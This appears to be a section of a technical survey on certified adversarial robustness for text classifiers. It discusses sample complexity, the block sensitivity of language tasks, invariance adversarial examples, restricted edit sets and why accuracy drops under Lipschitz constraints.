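Even when the classes are well separated, a robust classifier can be much harder to learn than an accurate one. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) constructs inputs with many large features and one tiny feature. The label is an arbitrary function of the large features, and the tiny feature also reveals the label. A model that reads the tiny feature is always right, but a small perturbation can erase that feature. A robust model has to learn the arbitrary function, which requires exponentially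 many examples in the number of features. With fewer examples, every learning algorithm has robust accuracy below 51% on average over the possible functions, although a perfect robust classifier exists.

This construction also works for text. Suppose each text contains 40 random bits, each written three times, and ends with a token for the label. A classifier that reads only the last token has perfect accuracy but radius 0. One that recovers each bit by majority vote and then applies the function has radius 1 against substitutions. But there are about 10¹² bit patterns, so a million examples cover at most one in a million. For the rest, a learner can only guess once an attacker has overwritten the last token. The gap is smaller for linear classifiers. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) proves that robust learning can need a number of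 examples proportional to the dimension, while ordinary learning needs a number that doesn't depend on it.

### Measuring how sensitive language tasks are

In *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021) estimated how many separate parts of a text can each change its correct label. For a string of bits, the *sensitivity* is the number of bits that change the answer when flipped alone. PARITY, which transformers have difficulty learning, has the highest sensitivity because flipping any bit changes the answer.

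Changing a phrase may reverse a text's label even when changing any one word of the phrase would not. Hahn and colleagues therefore divide a text into blocks of words. For each block, they draw plausible replacements from a language model and compute the variance of the resulting labels, which range from −1 to 1. The variance is 0 if every replacement gives the same label, and 1 if half the replacements give −1 and half give 1. The *block sensitivity* of a text is the largest total variance over all ways of dividing it into blocks.

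They estimated this for 15 tasks, using at least 150 texts for most of them. They used the language model XLNet to generate ten replacements per block, and for most tasks they got the labels from a version of RoBERTa trained on the task. They tried only some of the possible blocks, so the estimates are lower bounds. For 20 short film review sentences, they could try every block, which raised the average estimate from 1.35 to 1.59.

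For simple classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of customer reviews, most texts scored below 3. The highest averages came from three tasks that require reasoning, including RTE, where the task is to decide whether one statement follows from another. In one RTE example, the first statement is that Steve Jobs resigned from Apple, and the second is that he worked for Apple. Changing any one of five separate blocks could reverse the answer. Replacing "Apple" with "Google" in the second statement is enough, so a model that answers both versions correctly has radius 0.

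Simple models did worse on tasks with high sensitivity. Across tasks, the correlation between average block sensitivity and improvement over always guessing the most common label was −0.71 for a model that averages word vectors, −0.82 for an LSTM, and −0.05 for RoBERTa, a pre-trained model. A pre-trained model can therefore be accurate on a high-sensitivity task, even though that sensitivity limits its certified radius.

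The high scores for RTE might have come from RoBERTa's errors on unusual sentences, so Hahn and colleagues asked people to label the altered texts. Sensitivities based on human labels correlated with the original estimates at 0.85 for film reviews and 0.91 for RTE, and RTE remained clearly the more sensitive task.

Low block sensitivity does not guarantee a large radius. The radius depends on the shortest edit that changes the label, while block sensitivity depends on how many places allow a change and how likely the change is. The replacements also preserve the number of tokens, so they cannot insert a "not" and leave the rest of the sentence unchanged. "A gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" has a low score of 0.93, but putting "hardly" in front of it reverses its meaning.

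### When a model changes too little

If a model has a certified radius of 1 at "The film was good", it provably calls "The film was not good" positive too. Verified accuracy counts this as a success if the test set contains only the first sentence. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studies such *invariance adversarial examples*, where a small change alters the correct label but not the model's prediction.

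In one experiment, researchers changed MNIST images towards the closest image of a different digit. In one version, they tried to minimise the number of changed pixels, which is the Hamming distance between the images. For 55 of 100 images, at least 70% of the human raters agreed on a new digit, after changes to 26 of the 784 pixels on average. On those images, an ordinary network agreed with the raters 80% of the time, but a network designed to resist changes to a few pixels agreed only 38% of the time.

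They also tested a model proven to be at least 87% accurate when every pixel may change by up to 0.4. On 100 images altered automatically within this limit, its predictions matched the original labels 96% of the time but the raters' labels only 63% of the time. On 50 images altered by hand, its predictions matched the raters' labels 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but changes within the limit can make an image show a different digit.

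Distances between examples in a dataset can overstate how far an input can change before its correct label changes. Yang and colleagues found that MNIST images of different digits were at least 0.737 apart, which suggests that a radius of up to about 0.37 is safe. But an automated attack by Tramèr and colleagues changed the human label of 21% of the images without altering any pixel by more than 0.3.

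### Restricting the allowed edits

The usual remedy is to certify only against edits that should leave the label unchanged. Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, used interval bounds to certify classifiers against replacing any number of words with similar ones. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues did the same for synonyms and for typing errors between neighbouring keys, and later methods combined synonym lists with random smoothing. Inserting "not" is neither a synonym swap nor a likely typing error, so a certificate for "The film was good" no longer has to cover "The film was not good".

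The separation bound still applies to the allowed edits. If "fine" is on the lists of allowed substitutes for both "good" and "mediocre", then "The film was fine" is a variant of both the positive review "The film was good" and the negative review "The film was mediocre". No model can classify both reviews correctly and keep its answer on all their variants.

Whether a replacement preserves the label also depends on the sentence. In "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior", XLNet replaced "funny" with "honest" and "beautiful", but also with "bleak", which makes the review negative. XLNet selects words that fit the context, whether or not they are synonyms. Lists based on word vectors can have a similar problem, because opposites such as "good" and "bad" occur in similar contexts. A wrong entry trains the model to ignore a change that matters, and the list doesn't cover harmless changes that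 are missing from it. Certificates that weight each replacement by the distance between token vectors don't need a fixed list, but they depend on how well the vectors reflect meaning.

The certificate still does not cover paraphrases. "I enjoyed every minute of it" is six word edits away from "The film was good", while the negative version is one edit away. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with a task if inputs with the same label are always closer together than inputs with different labels. They prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the task, because a nearest-neighbour classifier that used it would always be right. A list can therefore cover some harmless edits, but we cannot expect a simple rule to cover them all.

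Restricting which texts count can also remove the intermediate texts that a path metric needs. "He walks" and "They walk" are two substitutions apart, but both texts in between, "They walks" and "He walk", are ungrammatical. If only grammatical sentences count and the distance is still Hamming distance, the separation bound for texts with different labels weakens from 2r + 1 to r + 1, because there may be no grammatical sentence within r substitutions of both. "He walks" and "They walk" could then have different labels and both have radius 1, which is impossible when all texts count. A larger radius may therefore reflect only the smaller set of texts, not a change in the model.

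Counting allowed edits restores the path metric, but the radius then limits the number of edits rather than the number of words that differ. Going from "good" to "mediocre" through "fine" takes two edits, although only one word differs.

### Does the lost accuracy come from the task or the method?

On SST-2, accuracy fell by 26 points when LipsLev limited the model's Lipschitz constant. A classifier can satisfy this limit and still be perfectly accurate, even though a single edit can reverse a sentence's sentiment. LipsLev requires only that the margin change by at most 1 per edit, and a margin of 1/2 for one label and −1/2 for the other meets that requirement. The lost accuracy must therefore come from how LipsLev enforces the limit, or from its training.

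The activation function may be one reason that networks with norm-limited layers cannot represent some functions. Brau and colleagues report that, for real inputs, ReLU networks with such layers cannot represent the absolute value function with its full slope. Activations that sort their inputs, or connections that add a layer's input to its output, can remove such restrictions.

The amount of data may be another. Prach and Lampert trained the same Lipschitz architecture to 93.2% ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 with one loss function and to 61.7% certified accuracy with another. Lipschitz networks could fit the training images robustly, but this robustness did not carry over to new images. Doubling the training set raised certified accuracy by about 5 points. If the same is true of text, RoBERTa's pre-training on large text collections may help explain why random deletion works so well with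 it.

On AG-News, that method verified more texts against a one-word edit than LipsLev classified correctly without any edits, so much better results than LipsLev's are possible on this task. This is plausible because a single edit rarely changes the topic of a news text.

For other tasks, the limit comes mainly from the task. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the GPT-4o-based detector of harmful requests came close to the largest average radius that an accurate detector can have, so a better method could increase that average very little under the same definition of an edit.

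High verified accuracy on sentiment can be a bad sign. Random masking certified more than half of the SST-2 sentences against any change of two words. But replacing one word in a sentence such as the one about bad behavior reverses its sentiment, so a certificate for that sentence would prove that the model misclassifies the altered version.

A test set can reveal such errors if it contains both versions of each text. Tramèr and colleagues mention work in which people made the fewest changes needed to reverse a document's meaning. If a test set consists of pairs that are one edit apart and have opposite labels, a model that is correct on one text with a certified radius of at least 1 must give the other text the same label, which is wrong. Its accuracy and its verified accuracy at one edit therefore sum to at most 100%, so a model with 90% accuracy can have a verified accuracy of at most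 10%.
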